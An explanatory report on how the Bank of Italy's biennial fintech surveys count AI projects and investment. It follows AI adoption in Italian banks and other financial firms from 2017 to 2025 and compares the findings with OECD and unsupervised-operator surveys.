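# The Bank of Italy's fintech surveys and the adoption of AI in Italian finance

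## How the Bank of Italy's fintech survey works

The Bank of Italy (Banca d'Italia), the country's central bank, has surveyed Italian banks and other financial firms every two years since 2017 about their investments in new technology. Firms report each project separately, giving its purpose, technology, stage of development and cost. "Fintech", short for financial technology, covers technology that changes how a firm lends, takes deposits, handles payments, manages investments or runs its own offices. The 2023 survey named fourteen technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI). Interpreting the AI results requires knowing the survey's counting rules.

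### Who answers

The Bank has reason to ask banks and other financial firms about fintech because supervising them is one of its functions (Banca d'Italia, 2026). The supervised firms, called intermediaries, include banks, payment institutions, asset managers and non-bank lenders. The European Central Bank directly supervises the larger banks, called significant banks, while national authorities supervise the smaller, less significant ones. Unsupervised operators are firms that offer technology or services for finance without authorisation as an intermediary. The Bank studies them separately in *Indagine Fintech sugli operatori italiani non vigilati* (Banca d'Italia, 2026).

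By 2017 regulators in Europe and beyond were trying to understand fintech well enough to write rules for it. *Il Fintech tra vincoli ed opportunità* (Cinque and Di Lullo, 2018) describes the aim as encouraging innovation without leaving gaps that let firms move business to wherever the rules were lightest. In May 2017 the Bank of Italy ran a fairly small first survey, reported in *Indagine conoscitiva sull'adozione delle innovazioni tecnologiche applicate ai servizi finanziari* (Banca d'Italia, 2017). The respondents were 93 intermediaries: 13 significant banking groups, 53 less significant ones, 23 non-bank intermediaries and four Italian subsidiaries of European banks. About three quarters planned to invest in fintech. In 2016 they had invested only 135 million euros in it, 92 percent of which came from the main banking groups.

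The Bank has since surveyed more institutions. For Banca d'Italia's *Indagine Fintech nel sistema finanziario italiano* (2019), published in December 2019, it approached 165 intermediaries, and 82 percent answered. It also wrote to 15 large technology suppliers, but only five replied and the Bank left their answers out. The 2021 survey covered the entire banking system (59 groups and 53 banks outside groups) and 51 non-bank intermediaries. Banca d'Italia's *Indagine Fintech nel sistema finanziario italiano* (2021), published in November 2021, reports 97 percent participation. In 2023 the Bank again covered every bank and raised the number of non-banks to 67. Banca d'Italia's *Indagine Fintech nel sistema finanziario italiano* (2024), published in April 2024, reports a response rate of 96.5 percent, and the banks that answered hold 97 percent of the system's assets. The fifth edition, which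 also covered both banks and non-banks, followed in December 2025. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Innovative companies, fintech banks lend more and better*, an article in the Italian business daily, gives its main totals.

The Bank of Italy chooses the non-bank firms for their volume of business or unusual business model, rather than at random. In 2019 and 2021 it also added some small firms because they were inclined to innovate. Percentages of "intermediaries" therefore combine a near-census of banks with a selected group of other firms, and they cannot be generalised to all Italian payment firms or asset managers.

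### From a project to a figure

The survey counts fintech projects, which are investments in technology meant to produce new processes, products, services or business models. For example, a bank might build a phone app for loan applications that uses a machine learning model, software that learns patterns from data, to estimate the chance that a borrower defaults. The bank would report one project and name its reference technology, the one technology on which the project is mainly built. If it named the app, the survey's technology figures would count the project under web and mobile platforms and would not include the machine learning.

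Most projects, like this one, combine technologies. In 2023, 58.6 percent of projects combined two technologies and another 33.7 percent combined three, but Banca d'Italia based its technology estimates only on each project's reference technology. The effect on AI's share can be roughly estimated for the 2019 edition, because Banca d'Italia also published the secondary technologies that year. AI was the main technology in 44 of 267 projects, about one in six, and a secondary technology in 24 more, 13 of which were built mainly on big data. Including those 24 would have raised AI's share to about one in four.

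The AI category covers machine learning, software that processes human language, and software that reasons from formally stated knowledge. Robotic process automation (RPA), which repeats fixed office tasks by rule and does not learn from data, is a separate category. The categories have changed over time. In 2019 the Bank grouped RPA with automated investment advisers under "robots", and by the 2025 edition it was tracking generative AI, meaning models that produce text, code or images, such as those behind chat assistants.

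The intermediary also says which business area it expects the project to affect most. In 2023 the main areas were intermediation (credit and deposits), payments, investment and insurance services, risk management, and operations (back office, support to internal functions and customer assistance). Choosing an area takes judgement, and in 2019 the Bank noticed that firms had put similar projects in different areas. It corrected only the plain mistakes. Unfinished projects also count. In 2023, 64 percent of projects were in production, but 14 percent were still prototypes or proofs of concept, which are trial versions built to test whether an idea works before it goes into use.

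For each project, the intermediary reports what it spent in the past two years, estimates what it will spend in the next two, and gives a single sum for all later spending until the project goes into production. In the 2023 survey, intermediaries reported spending 600 million euros in 2021–2022. They expected to spend 901 million in 2023–2024 and another 380 million from 2025 onwards. The published report adds these three figures to get 1.88 billion euros, less than a third of which was spent in a period that had already ended.

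Successive editions of the survey cover overlapping periods and include some of the same projects. Of the 430 projects in the 2023 edition, 159 had already appeared in the previous one. Adding the totals of two editions would therefore count much of the money twice. The survey counts shareholdings in fintech companies separately. Their nominal value in 2023 was 1.1 billion euros, five times the figure two years earlier.

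### Total spending since 2017

| Period | Forecast early in the period (million euros) | Spending later reported (million euros) | Share of banks' IT spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2018 | – | 233 | 1.5% |
| 2019–2020 | 391 | 456 | 3.1% |
| 2021–2022 | 530 | 600 | 5.0% |
| 2023–2024 | 901 | about 1,000 | – |
| 2025–2026 | about 1,000 (1.4% above 2023–2024) | – | – |

Across the full sample, expected spending for 2023–2024 was 3.8 times that of 2017–2018. The survey grew over the same period, but that does not seem to explain the rise. Banca d'Italia found a multiple of almost 4.2 for the intermediaries present in all of the 2019, 2021 and 2023 surveys.

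The 2016 figure of 135 million is not comparable with the later ones because the Bank changed its method in 2019. It revised its list of technologies and began recording spending when firms paid it out, whereas the first survey had recorded costs in the period to which they belonged. The apparent drop from 135 million in 2016 to about 117 million a year in 2017–2018 is therefore not evidence that spending fell.

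Intermediaries have spent more than they forecast every time. They exceeded their forecasts by 17 percent in 2019–2020, 13 percent in 2021–2022 and about 11 percent in 2023–2024, when they forecast €901 million and spent roughly €1 billion. One likely reason is that a forecast includes only projects a firm already has in mind, while the next survey also counts projects it started later. The rise in the response rate from 82 to 97 percent probably also contributed to the 2019–2020 gap.

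The latest estimate, according to Il Sole 24 Ore, is that intermediaries will spend 1.4 percent more in 2025–2026 than in the previous two years. Firms forecast much larger increases in earlier editions: 68 percent in 2019, 16 percent in 2021 and 50 percent in 2023. If they have underestimated by as much as usual, spending will rise by about 13 to 19 percent. That would still be the slowest growth in the series, well below the 32 percent between 2019–2020 and 2021–2022. Three past errors are weak evidence for this correction, but they suggest that spending may grow more than the forecast.

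Banks' fintech investment is small compared with their total IT spending, though its share has grown from 1.5 to 5.0 percent. The share depends heavily on which IT spending is counted. In the 2019 edition, Banca d'Italia reported that the 185 million euros banks invested in fintech in 2017–2018 equalled 23.5 percent of what they spent on buying software, hardware and equipment, but only 1.7 percent of what they spent on running their IT systems. Later editions add the two kinds of spending together, which gives 1.5 percent for those years because running costs are much larger. Most of a bank's IT budget seems to go on running existing systems. In 2023, the obstacle to fintech investment that intermediaries named most often was the difficulty of connecting new projects to these systems, cited by 16.8 percent of the sample. Banca d'Italia has no comparable IT figures for non-bank intermediaries.

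### A few large investors

| Edition | Share of the five largest investors | Share of the ten largest | Mean investment per intermediary (million euros) | Median (million euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 61.9% | 77.2% | 7.5 | 0.57 |
| 2021 | 71.8% | 84.7% | 10.6 | 0.64 |
| 2023 | 81.0% | 87.5% | 18.8 | about 1.2 |

Based on the share in the last row, the ten largest investors accounted for about 1.65 billion of the 1.88 billion euros invested in 2023, and all the others together for some 235 million. Almost no investor spent close to the mean of 18.8 million. Half spent less than about 1.2 million, and without a few very large projects the mean would have been 12.4 million. The median doubled between 2021 and 2023, so the growth was not confined to the largest investors. In the 2025 edition, spending was still "highly concentrated", according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

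Some of this mirrors the structure of Italian banking. Ten significant groups hold about 80 percent of the system's assets, according to *Banche, redditività ai massimi dal 2008*, a summary of the Bank's annual report by the finance workers' union Fisac CGIL. But less significant banks accounted for 40 percent of banks' fintech investment in the 2023 survey, about twice their share of assets. In 2021 Banca d'Italia found that the top ten investors included small and medium-sized banks, non-bank lenders and one or two asset managers. Only three of the ten had also been on the list in 2019.

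So few firms account for the totals that one firm's arrival or departure can shift a national percentage. Payment and electronic-money institutions' share of spending fell from 14.7 percent in the 2021 edition to 1.4 percent in the 2023 edition, while the banks' share rose from 76.5 to 95 percent. The fall could reflect declining interest in technology among these institutions, but it could equally reflect the end of a handful of large projects, since the top ten spenders no longer included any non-banks by 2023.

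A single project can have the same effect. In 2019 one project cost 201.6 million euros, close to a third of all spending in that edition. Its reference technology was application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one firm's software use another's data and functions. APIs accounted for 52 percent of spending that year. Without that project, their share falls to 29 percent and every other technology's share rises, even though the amount spent on those technologies is unchanged.

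### Projects, money and firms

The Bank publishes percentages of projects, of investment and of intermediaries, which measure different things. In 2023, operations had the most projects of any area, a quarter of the total, but 8.9 percent of the investment. Payments had 14 percent of the projects and 39.4 percent of the investment, most of it in projects that firms had begun before the previous survey. In a share of projects, a cheap trial counts as much as a platform that costs hundreds of millions. Some proofs of concept have no cash flow yet, so they count as projects but add nothing to the investment total.

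The percentage of firms using or developing a type of technology can differ widely from its share of projects or investment. In 2023, about 80 percent of intermediaries used or were developing at least one new technology against money laundering, but only 43 of the 430 projects (10 percent) related to money laundering. The whole risk management area, which includes projects aimed mainly at preventing money laundering, received 2.5 percent of the investment. The percentage of firms counts each firm once, however many tools it has, and a tool already in use may not need a new project.

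Banca d'Italia reports that AI was the reference technology of 16.5 percent of projects in 2023. This figure does not measure the share of banks that use AI, which could be much higher if many banks had one small project each or used AI in projects classified under another technology, or lower if a few banks ran most of the AI projects. It does not measure AI's share of spending either. In 2019, AI accounted for about a sixth of projects and 3 percent of spending.

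## Machine learning in the surveys of 2017 to 2023

The Bank of Italy's surveys track the number of AI projects in Italian finance from 2019 onwards. For 2017 there is evidence of interest in AI but no comparable count, because the Bank grouped AI with big data, cloud computing and APIs when it classified that year's more than 280 projects. Cinque and Di Lullo list these supporting technologies among the main interests of the significant banks. They also list automated customer service, including chatbots, which answer customers' questions in conversation, and robo-advisers, which recommend investments.

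AI was probably a minor expense in 2017. The main banking groups accounted for nearly all fintech spending, and according to Banca d'Italia they spent mostly on letting customers use their accounts, make payments and prove their identity remotely. A chart of Banca d'Italia data in a research note by the Italian bank BNL (2018) shows that 6 percent of large banks had no fintech initiative planned, against 27 percent of small ones.

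### 2019: small trials

In 2019, AI was the reference technology of 44 projects worth a total of 18.8 million euros. The median AI project cost 108,000 euros, while the median for all fintech projects was 250,000. The Bank of Italy classed 43 percent of the AI projects as proofs of concept, the highest proportion for any technology. Another 23 percent were in production, compared with 42 percent of all fintech projects.

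Most of the projects to improve customer assistance relied on AI, chatbots in particular. Other firms used AI to estimate which customers were likely to buy a product, devise automatic investment strategies, or score the risk of a payment, which helped them comply with new European payment rules. The Bank noted that a programming error in a marketing model could send a campaign to the wrong customers.

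Firms were most careful about using machine learning against money laundering. A few were testing it, with what the Bank described as extreme caution, to pick out high-risk customers and to decide which suspicious transactions staff should examine first. They also tended to build AI themselves, partly because the most advanced systems are opaque and partly because they feared losing control of critical processes. The Bank gave the example of deep learning, a form of machine learning that uses many-layered networks, in money laundering checks. It considered any verdict on the effectiveness of fintech investment provisional, since many projects were still at the design or development stage.

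The count of 44 AI projects is low because the Bank's definition of AI that year excluded software used for big data, advanced analytics and RPA. Yet by the Bank's own definitions, advanced analytics often included machine learning, and RPA included automation based on AI. Big data projects alone were worth 101 million euros, more than five times the AI total, and some of that money probably paid for machine learning.

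### 2021: fewer projects, more money

Two years later the number of AI projects had fallen to 38, but their value had almost tripled to 54.9 million euros. Banca d'Italia split the category for the first time, into machine learning and natural language processing, which is software that interprets and handles human language. Machine learning accounted for 26 projects worth 29.9 million euros, and natural language processing for 12 projects worth 25 million. The average AI project now cost 1.4 million euros, up from 426,000.

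The fall in numbers does not seem to come from firms naming a different reference technology. Machine learning was a secondary technology in another 24 projects in 2021, the same number as AI in 2019. AI's share of projects, including both main and secondary uses, fell from about 25 to 19 percent.

The Bank attributed the growth in spending mainly to digital lending, in which customers apply for and receive loans online. Specialised companies supplied systems that combined machine learning with large datasets to judge whether an applicant was likely to repay. If the applicant agreed to share data from accounts at other banks, payments in and out of those accounts also helped determine the risk class. A few firms used such methods to lend almost instantly, but only for consumer loans and revolving credit. All but one of the projects that used machine learning for credit scoring were directly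 connected with granting loans. The exception supported the firm's internal rating models.

Compliance departments had begun to use machine learning to compare new regulations with existing ones and identify new obligations. Language software checked customers' documents against the law and company policy, and helped write investment reports. Work to combat money laundering remained small. The Bank counted five projects, worth 4.7 million euros, that applied AI or big data to customers' risk profiles and transactions. Firms mostly used these techniques to improve software they already had, for example by reducing the false alarms produced when a customer's name resembles one on a watch list.

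### 2023: AI returns to its 2019 share

In 2023, AI was the reference technology for about 71 of 430 projects (16.5 percent). It ranked second, behind web and mobile platforms (20.5 percent) and just ahead of APIs (14.9 percent). Banca d'Italia reported that spending on AI had also risen but gave no total in euros.

| Edition | AI projects | Share of all projects | AI investment (million euros) | Share of all investment |
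|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 44 of 267 | 16.5% | 18.8 | 3.0% |
| 2021 | 38 of 329 | 11.6% | 54.9 | 4.3% |
| 2023 | about 71 of 430 | 16.5% | more than 54.9 | at least 2.9% |

The number of AI projects and the total number of fintech projects both grew by about 60 percent between 2019 and 2023, so AI's share of projects was the same in both years. Because the 2019 definition of AI was narrower, its share may have fallen on a constant definition.

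The 16.5 percent share of projects built mainly on AI could understate how far AI had spread, because it excludes projects that used AI as a secondary technology. There was much more scope for such use by 2023, when 92 percent of projects combined two or more technologies, up from 38 percent in 2021, although the increase may partly reflect a change in how firms filled in the questionnaire.

### What firms used AI for in 2023

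In lending, firms used AI to calculate credit scores automatically and to spot borrowers who might soon have trouble repaying. Five new risk management projects, none of them in production yet, aimed to predict defaults more accurately, typically by applying AI to less common data such as current account transactions. Lenders had other scoring projects under way, some of which used data on the card payments a shop received or how much a customer drove a hybrid car in electric mode. These may not all have used AI, because the Bank of Italy's definition of credit scoring also covers ordinary statistical models.

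Some intermediaries automated the collection of loan documents or gave employees their own chatbot. One AI system analysed the meaning of a compliance department's past opinions and drafted new ones consistent with them. Other systems grouped similar customers and suggested suitable products to sales staff.

Twelve new projects, worth 13 million euros, dealt with customer assistance. They included chatbots, video meetings and tools for sharing and signing documents. They mainly used web and mobile applications and AI.

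Most of the six new compliance projects used machine learning, mainly to monitor regulations and alert the firm when a change affected its business. Five internal audit projects, one of them in production, used AI, RPA and big data, sometimes together, to detect fraud by employees and unauthorised access to company databases, and to help auditors work through checklists.

**Money laundering.** Nineteen new projects dealt mainly with money laundering, and about half were in production. They included searches for negative news about customers and machine learning alerts for suspicious transactions. As in 2021, firms also used machine learning to reduce false alarms and put the most serious cases first. A few firms were building tools to map the network of people and companies with whom a customer exchanged money. Software that reads the text accompanying a bank transfer was still uncommon.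 Staff then examined the transactions these tools selected.

About 20 percent of intermediaries had machine learning in production for money laundering checks in 2023, only two percentage points more than in 2021. Over the same period, the share using digital identities for these checks rose by almost 16 points. The Bank suggested that concerns about personal data were holding back technologies that make heavy use of customer information. According to Cinque and Di Lullo, firms had already complained in 2017 that privacy rules were too restrictive.

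### The 13 projects that combined AI with RPA

The Bank looked more closely at 13 projects from the 2023 survey that used both AI and RPA, together worth 14 million euros. Most aimed to improve internal processes, especially in the back office and lending. The two technologies seldom depended on each other and at most handled separate stages of the same project. In money laundering checks, for instance, RPA collected customer data in a standard form and AI looked for suspicious transactions.

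Banca d'Italia found RPA highly effective for repetitive manual tasks that could be standardised. AI was less dependable because its results were limited by the quality and quantity of the data, and the Bank judged it unreliable where a firm's historical data did not go back far enough. This is a particular problem in lending, because a model learns to recognise bad loans from earlier loans whose outcome is known. A lender with only a few years of records has few defaults to train a model on, and perhaps none from a recession. That may be one reason the five new default prediction projects had not reached production, though some may just have started late.

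This finding is the most direct judgement of AI's performance in the four surveys, but it rests on a small group that the Bank chose for its combination of technologies. The Bank published no error rates or comparisons with older methods. The finding is a reason to ask how much data a lender has before trusting its model, but it is weak evidence about the other AI projects, many of which, such as chatbots, do not need a long record of loans.

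### Many projects, little money

AI and RPA were the main technologies in operations, the area that had a quarter of all projects in 2023 but 8.9 percent of the money. The difference comes from the size of the projects:

| Area | Projects | Investment (million euros) | Average per project (million euros) | Expected revenue (million euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediation | 97 | 818.4 | 8.4 | 928.9 |
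| Payments | 61 | 738.7 | 12.1 | 480.2 |
| Operations | 109 | 166.7 | 1.5 | 609.6 |
| Risk management | 60 | 46.3 | 0.8 | 34.7 |

The average payments project cost about eight times as much as the average operations project. A few very large investments pull up the figures for payments and intermediation, while much of the work in operations consists of automating individual tasks. The 18 new back-office projects, for example, cost about 10 million euros in total.

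Ranking areas by investment therefore makes those where firms most often used AI look unimportant. Investment is more informative about where firms are risking their capital, but the number of projects is a better guide to how many things they are trying.

The ranking changes again when based on expected revenue. Firms forecast 610 million euros from operations, more than from payments and 3.7 times what they planned to invest. They expected almost all of it to come from projects that were not in the previous survey. These are the firms' own forecasts and cover every technology used in operations, so they do not show that AI is unusually profitable.

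### Obstacles and risks

Firms in the 2023 survey named obstacles to fintech investment in general. The most common was still the difficulty of connecting new projects to old IT systems. Next came insufficient demand, named by 11.4 percent of the sample, and a shortage of people with the right skills, named by 10.8 percent, up from 8.9 percent in 2021. The share that blamed complex or immature technology rose from 0.6 to 4.2 percent, or from one firm to seven. Complaints about restrictive regulation fell by half, to 4.2 percent.

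The risk figures also cover all fintech projects. Firms expected 44 percent of projects to reduce operational risk, which includes losses from errors, fraud and system failures, and 19 percent to increase it. Their greatest worry was reliance on outside technology suppliers. They expected a quarter of projects to increase this risk through greater use of cloud services and partnerships. Firms developed only 29 percent of projects in-house.

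AI probably contributed to this reliance. In 2019 firms preferred to develop AI themselves, but the share of their partnerships with other companies that involved AI grew from 10 percent in 2021 to 14 percent in 2023, mainly for risk management and lending. Four fifths of the partners worked with only one intermediary, so these partnerships give little sign that Italian finance as a whole depended on one or two AI suppliers. An individual bank could still find it hard to replace the company that supplied its credit model.

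### Why 72 percent and 16.5 percent can both be right

In a speech on 5 June 2024, two months after the 2023 results came out, the Bank of Italy said that 72 percent of intermediaries had adopted AI. This does not conflict with the 16.5 percent figure, which is a share of projects rather than firms. But the 72 percent cannot simply be the share of firms that reported a project built mainly on AI.

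The survey's figures rule that out. The answers on obstacles imply a sample of 167 intermediaries, and 72 percent of that is about 120. Only about 71 projects had AI as their reference technology, so even if each had belonged to a different firm, they would have covered no more than 43 percent of the sample. If the speech referred to the same firms, at least 49 of those it counted as adopters had no such project.

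The most likely explanation is that the 72 percent includes firms that used AI as a secondary technology or already had an AI tool in use, neither of which would necessarily add to the 16.5 percent. About 34 intermediaries had machine learning in production for money laundering checks alone.

The 72 percent figure is therefore the better indication of how many firms had some contact with AI by 2024, while the 16.5 percent figure better indicates how often AI was the main purpose of a new investment. Neither figure measures how much a firm relied on AI.

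## Generative AI in the 2025 survey

The 2025 survey covers spending in 2023 and 2024, the first two full years after ChatGPT's launch. AI was again one of the four technologies firms adopted most, along with web and mobile platforms, APIs and cloud computing. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the share of projects based on generative AI or cloud computing grew, while the share based on APIs or distributed ledgers (such as blockchains) fell.

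### How much AI investment grew

Italian intermediaries' investment in projects that incorporate AI more than quadrupled in two years. Luigi Federico Signorini (2025), speaking as the Bank of Italy's senior deputy governor, reported this in a July 2025 speech, *Artificial intelligence in finance*. Generative AI led in both total investment and the number of new initiatives. The Bank published the survey five months after the speech. Signorini did not name it as his source, but these results probably come from the same data.

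The quadrupling allows only a rough estimate of the amount invested. The last published total for projects built mainly on AI was 54.9 million euros, in the 2021 edition, and the Bank reported a rise in 2023 without giving an amount. If Signorini was comparing the totals of the 2023 and 2025 editions on the same definition, AI projects would now be worth more than 220 million euros. That is roughly a tenth of the two billion euros that intermediaries spent or planned to spend between 2023 and 2026, compared with 4.3 percent of investment in the 2021 edition. But projects that "incorporate" AI may include projects in which AI is secondary. In that case the starting point was higher than 54.9 million euros, and projects built mainly on AI could be worth less than this estimate.

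Even after this growth, innovation is a small part of banks' costs. Their spending on the most innovative technology projects rose from less than 0.5 percent of operating costs in 2017–2018 to almost 1.5 percent in 2023–2024, according to Signorini, and AI accounts for only part of this spending.

### From payments to operations

Payments, credit intermediation and operations accounted for 88.5 percent of investment in the 2025 survey, down from about 92 percent in 2023. The split among the three changed more, as payments lost a significant part of their share to operations.

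AI probably contributed to this shift. It was already one of the two main technologies in operations in 2023, and generative AI suits operations work because much of it is reading and writing documents. Operations projects were worth 167 million euros in 2023. If AI investment rose from about 55 million to 220 million, the increase alone would roughly double that figure if it all went to operations. But some of the money will have gone to other areas, and cloud computing was growing too.

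The fall in the payments share is weak evidence that firms chose AI over payments technology. Most of the payments investment in 2023 was in older projects, and the share would have dropped as these finished even if firms were still as interested in payments.

### Generative AI for new projects, older machine learning for lending

The Bank of Italy reports that generative AI accounts for the largest share of AI investment and projects, but core services such as lending and deposits still rely mainly on older machine learning.

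A credit model's results are easier to check than a generative model's. A lender can compare the credit model's estimates with what borrowers later did, and measure whether a new model does better than the old one. A generative model is useful for summarising a contract or drafting a reply to a customer, but its text often has no single correct answer to be checked against, and a fluent summary can contain an invented clause. An employee who reads the draft can catch such a mistake before it does harm. This makes internal work a natural place to start, and may explain why firms have been slower to let generative AI decide who gets a loan.

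Older machine learning is well established in lending at the largest banks. Signorini reported that about three quarters of significant banks used AI and big data to assess creditworthiness, and another 10 percent had projects under development. Italy has only ten or so significant groups, so three quarters is seven or eight of them and 10 percent is one. The figures also don't distinguish a bank that applies a model to one type of consumer loan from a bank that applies it to every loan.

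This wide use helps explain why generative AI leads in investment. Firms start many projects when they begin to adopt a technology, but a bank that already has a credit model may not need a new project for it. Generative AI's lead in investment is therefore weak evidence of how much of a bank's work it does.

Lending is also less automated than the use of credit models might suggest. In the 2025 survey, firms commonly acquired customers online, but few offered loans or deposits entirely online. A bank can use machine learning to score an application and still have an employee decide on it.

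### What the lending models seem to achieve

The survey measures investment rather than results, but two Bank of Italy studies, both cited by Signorini, offer some evidence on whether these tools change who gets credit. *Screening and monitoring by banks that use AI and big data*, by Branzoli, Rainone, Supino and Fuster, supports his statement that AI can improve access to credit for businesses with short credit histories or fragmented information. Such firms are hard to judge by traditional methods, which use a narrower set of data. He added that banks were also using AI to detect early signs that a loan was deteriorating.

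The other study, by Del Prete, Schiaffi and Soggia, examines banks that invested in fintech projects to evaluate customers. It combines the Bank's central register of loans with a regional survey of banks, and identifies innovative companies from a special section of the business register created under a 2012 law on start-ups. The banks that had invested gave their existing innovative customers more loans, at lower rates, than other intermediaries did. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the lending relationships also lasted longer, and that the probability of the loans deteriorating did not change significantly.

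The result on loan quality matters most, because a bank can always lend more by accepting worse borrowers. But banks that invest in new technology may differ in other ways that make them better at lending to innovative companies, such as having more specialised staff. The study covers fintech investment in customer evaluation generally, so it cannot show how much of the difference is due to machine learning, and it provides no evidence for using generative AI in lending.

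### Strategy, governance and skills

According to the Bank of Italy, 79 percent of intermediaries include AI in their digital strategy, but only 33 percent have dedicated AI governance, meaning rules and responsibilities specifically for AI.

If the 33 percent is a share of all intermediaries, at least 46 percent of them have AI in their strategy but no dedicated governance. If it is a share only of those with AI in their strategy, 26 percent of all intermediaries have such governance. Either way, most firms that plan to use AI have no separate structure for overseeing it. Some of them may not use AI yet, and others may apply their existing rules on IT, data protection and risk models. Banks have long had procedures for validating statistical models, so those rules fit a credit model fairly well, but they fit less well when hundreds of employees use a chat assistant for tasks nobody listed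 in advance.

The 79 percent also does not show that adoption rose by seven percentage points from 2024, when the Bank counted 72 percent of intermediaries as AI adopters. A firm can include AI in its strategy before it has a working system, and an employee can use an AI tool outside that strategy. The OECD asked a more direct question in its survey of Italian finance, and 39 percent of respondents reported using AI in their everyday operations.

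In 2024, firms rated their own AI skills at 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 5. Their target for 2025–2026 was 2.6, just above the middle of the scale.

Self-ratings like these are hard to interpret. A firm that has never run an AI project may overrate its staff, then lower the score once a project reveals gaps in their skills, so a falling score could reflect real progress. The target is useful mainly as a sign that firms consider their present skills inadequate, as the 2023 survey also suggested.

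### The limits Bank officials see

In *Sostenere l'innovazione per innovare la finanza*, a speech given on 16 January 2026, Chiara Scotti, a deputy governor of the Bank, also named skills among the limits on innovation. Drawing on the new survey, she also pointed to operational and reputational risks and the cost of integrating new technology. Generative AI does not remove the problem of integration. An assistant that drafts letters can run separately from a bank's main systems, but one that answers questions about a customer's account needs access to them.

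Intermediaries can obtain skills they lack by investing in technology companies. According to *Sostenere l'innovazione per innovare la finanza*, their stakes in such companies were worth more than one billion euros in 2024. This support went mainly to payments and to AI and cloud projects. The total was 1.1 billion in the 2023 survey, so there is no clear sign that generative AI led to a new round of share purchases.

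Buying technology from outside makes firms more dependent on their suppliers. Signorini warned in 2025 that many firms could come to rely on a limited number of providers, that they might be concentrated in a few places, and that contracts and technical arrangements had to be robust. The 2023 survey showed little sign of such concentration, but generative AI could increase it even if each firm kept the same number of partners. Few companies train the largest models, and many smaller suppliers build products on them. Ten banks with ten different suppliers could all lose a service at once if those suppliers used the same model and it failed. To detect this risk, a supervisor would need to know which model each product runs on as well as who sold it.

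Signorini's concerns included the quality, accuracy and representativeness of training data, the consent of the people whose data firms use, and possible systematic bias against some customers. These concerns apply differently to the two kinds of AI. A bank that trains a credit model on its own loans can check those records for missing groups, but a bank that buys access to a large generative model usually cannot inspect the training data, so it has to rely on testing the model's answers.

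## How other surveys of Italian finance compare

Some of the companies that supply technology to Italian banks are unsupervised, so the fintech survey covers them only indirectly, through the intermediaries that hire them. The Bank of Italy has surveyed unsupervised operators separately twice. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that advises on economic policy, has also surveyed supervised firms across Italian finance, including insurers and pension funds, about AI.

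### Unsupervised operators

No official list of unsupervised fintech firms exists. For the first edition, Banca d'Italia started with more than 600 companies it knew from public reports or its own innovation offices, and identified 339 as unsupervised fintech firms. Between February and April 2025 it received 132 questionnaires about 2024. It discarded those that were incomplete or came from supervised firms, which left 121. Banca d'Italia published the second edition, about 2025, on 21 October 2026. This time 157 of 336 firms took part, according to the news agency report *Operatori fintech non vigilati* (Teleborsa, 2026).

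| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms analysed | 121 | 157 |
| Share of the firms identified | 36% | 47% |
| Financed mainly from own funds | 82% | 84% |
| Collaborate with at least one intermediary | 60% | 66% |
| Stopped at least one project | 16% | about 25% |
| Registered office in northern Italy | 75% | 67% |

In the first edition, 73 firms, or 60 percent, used AI. Big data and advanced analytics came next with 60 firms, followed by blockchains and similar ledgers with 37 and robotic process automation with 18. The Bank also asked each firm for its main technology, and 29 percent named AI, so about half the firms that used AI relied mainly on something else. The fintech survey's technology figures leave out such secondary use. AI was again the most widespread technology in the second edition.

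Most of these firms are very small. In 2024, 63 percent had ten employees or fewer, including 11 percent with no permanent employees. In 2025, 44 percent had fintech revenue below 200,000 euros. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Fintech*, another agency report, adds that 64 percent invested less than 200,000 euros a year in innovative products and services. The median intermediary in the 2023 fintech survey reported investing about 1.2 million euros, though over several years.

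Raising money was also their main worry in the first edition, where 60 percent called it a major or total obstacle to developing their technology and only 30 percent said the same about a lack of skills. Intermediaries complained more about old IT systems and missing skills. In the second edition, the greatest obstacle to expansion was the complexity of large clients' purchasing procedures.

In 2024, 43 percent of the operators collaborated with banks, the most common financial partners, 35 percent with other financial intermediaries and 27 percent with payment or electronic-money institutions. The question excluded agreements that only involved selling a product or service, so more operators may have intermediaries as customers. If a bank gets its credit model from a company with six employees and no outside investors, that company may run out of money, which is less likely with a large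 cloud provider.

These percentages describe only the firms that answered, and the Bank warned both times against treating them as representative. Firms that sell AI may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about innovation than firms that sell payment software, and struggling firms may not have time. If none of the 218 firms that were identified in 2025 but did not answer used AI, the true rate would be 22 percent, and if all of them did, it would be 86 percent. This range does not account for firms that the Bank never found.

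Changes between the editions are also uncertain. The share of firms collaborating with an intermediary rose from 60 to 66 percent, but a six-point difference could easily arise by chance even between two random samples of this size. These samples were not random, and different firms may have answered each time, so the rise may not reflect closer ties with banks.

### The OECD survey

The OECD developed its questionnaire with the Bank of Italy, the European Commission and the other Italian financial authorities, and sent it to 917 supervised firms in the second quarter of 2025. It received 450 replies, a response rate of 49 percent. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Italian Financial Markets*, published in April 2026, reports that 174 of the firms that replied, or 39 percent, were using AI.

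The rate was 70 percent among insurers, 59 percent among banks, near 30 percent among asset managers, wealth managers and investment advisers, and 10 percent among pension funds. The banking figures are weak evidence about mutual banks, which are cooperatives owned by their members, because only about 11 percent of them answered. Most of those that answered used AI.

Firms used AI mostly for general office and analytical work. The most common category was analysing data and generating output such as text, and the most common specific application was detecting and preventing fraud. Few firms used AI to develop new products or to process trades after they were made. Three quarters of the firms using AI reported more efficient operations, and 62 percent reported higher productivity. Fewer than 3 percent reported better portfolio allocation, trading strategies or execution of trades. These are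 the firms' own assessments, and the OECD published no measurements to check them against.

Firms reported 379 current uses of AI in data analysis and output generation and 761 planned for the next three years. 174 firms answered the question about current uses and 360 answered the one about future uses, an average of about 2.2 current uses per firm and 2.1 planned ones. The growth firms expect therefore comes mainly from more firms using AI rather than more uses per firm.

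Of the 174 firms using AI, 84 percent were using or developing generative models, 56 percent used machine learning to classify or group data, and 48 percent used language-processing software. The OECD noted that generative AI ranked first partly because the survey split older methods into several categories. About a third of all 450 respondents were using or developing generative AI.

The OECD also asked about general-purpose AI, meaning models that can handle many tasks, such as the large language models behind chat assistants. Of the firms that described their models, 73 percent used standard licensed products, 23 percent had models tailored to a particular use, and 19 percent had trained a model further on their own data (firms could give more than one answer). Credit underwriting and pricing were among the least common uses, which agrees with the Bank's finding that lending still relies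 mainly on older machine learning. The fintech survey could miss some use of general-purpose AI, because a firm that buys standard licences for its staff may not think of the purchase as a fintech project.

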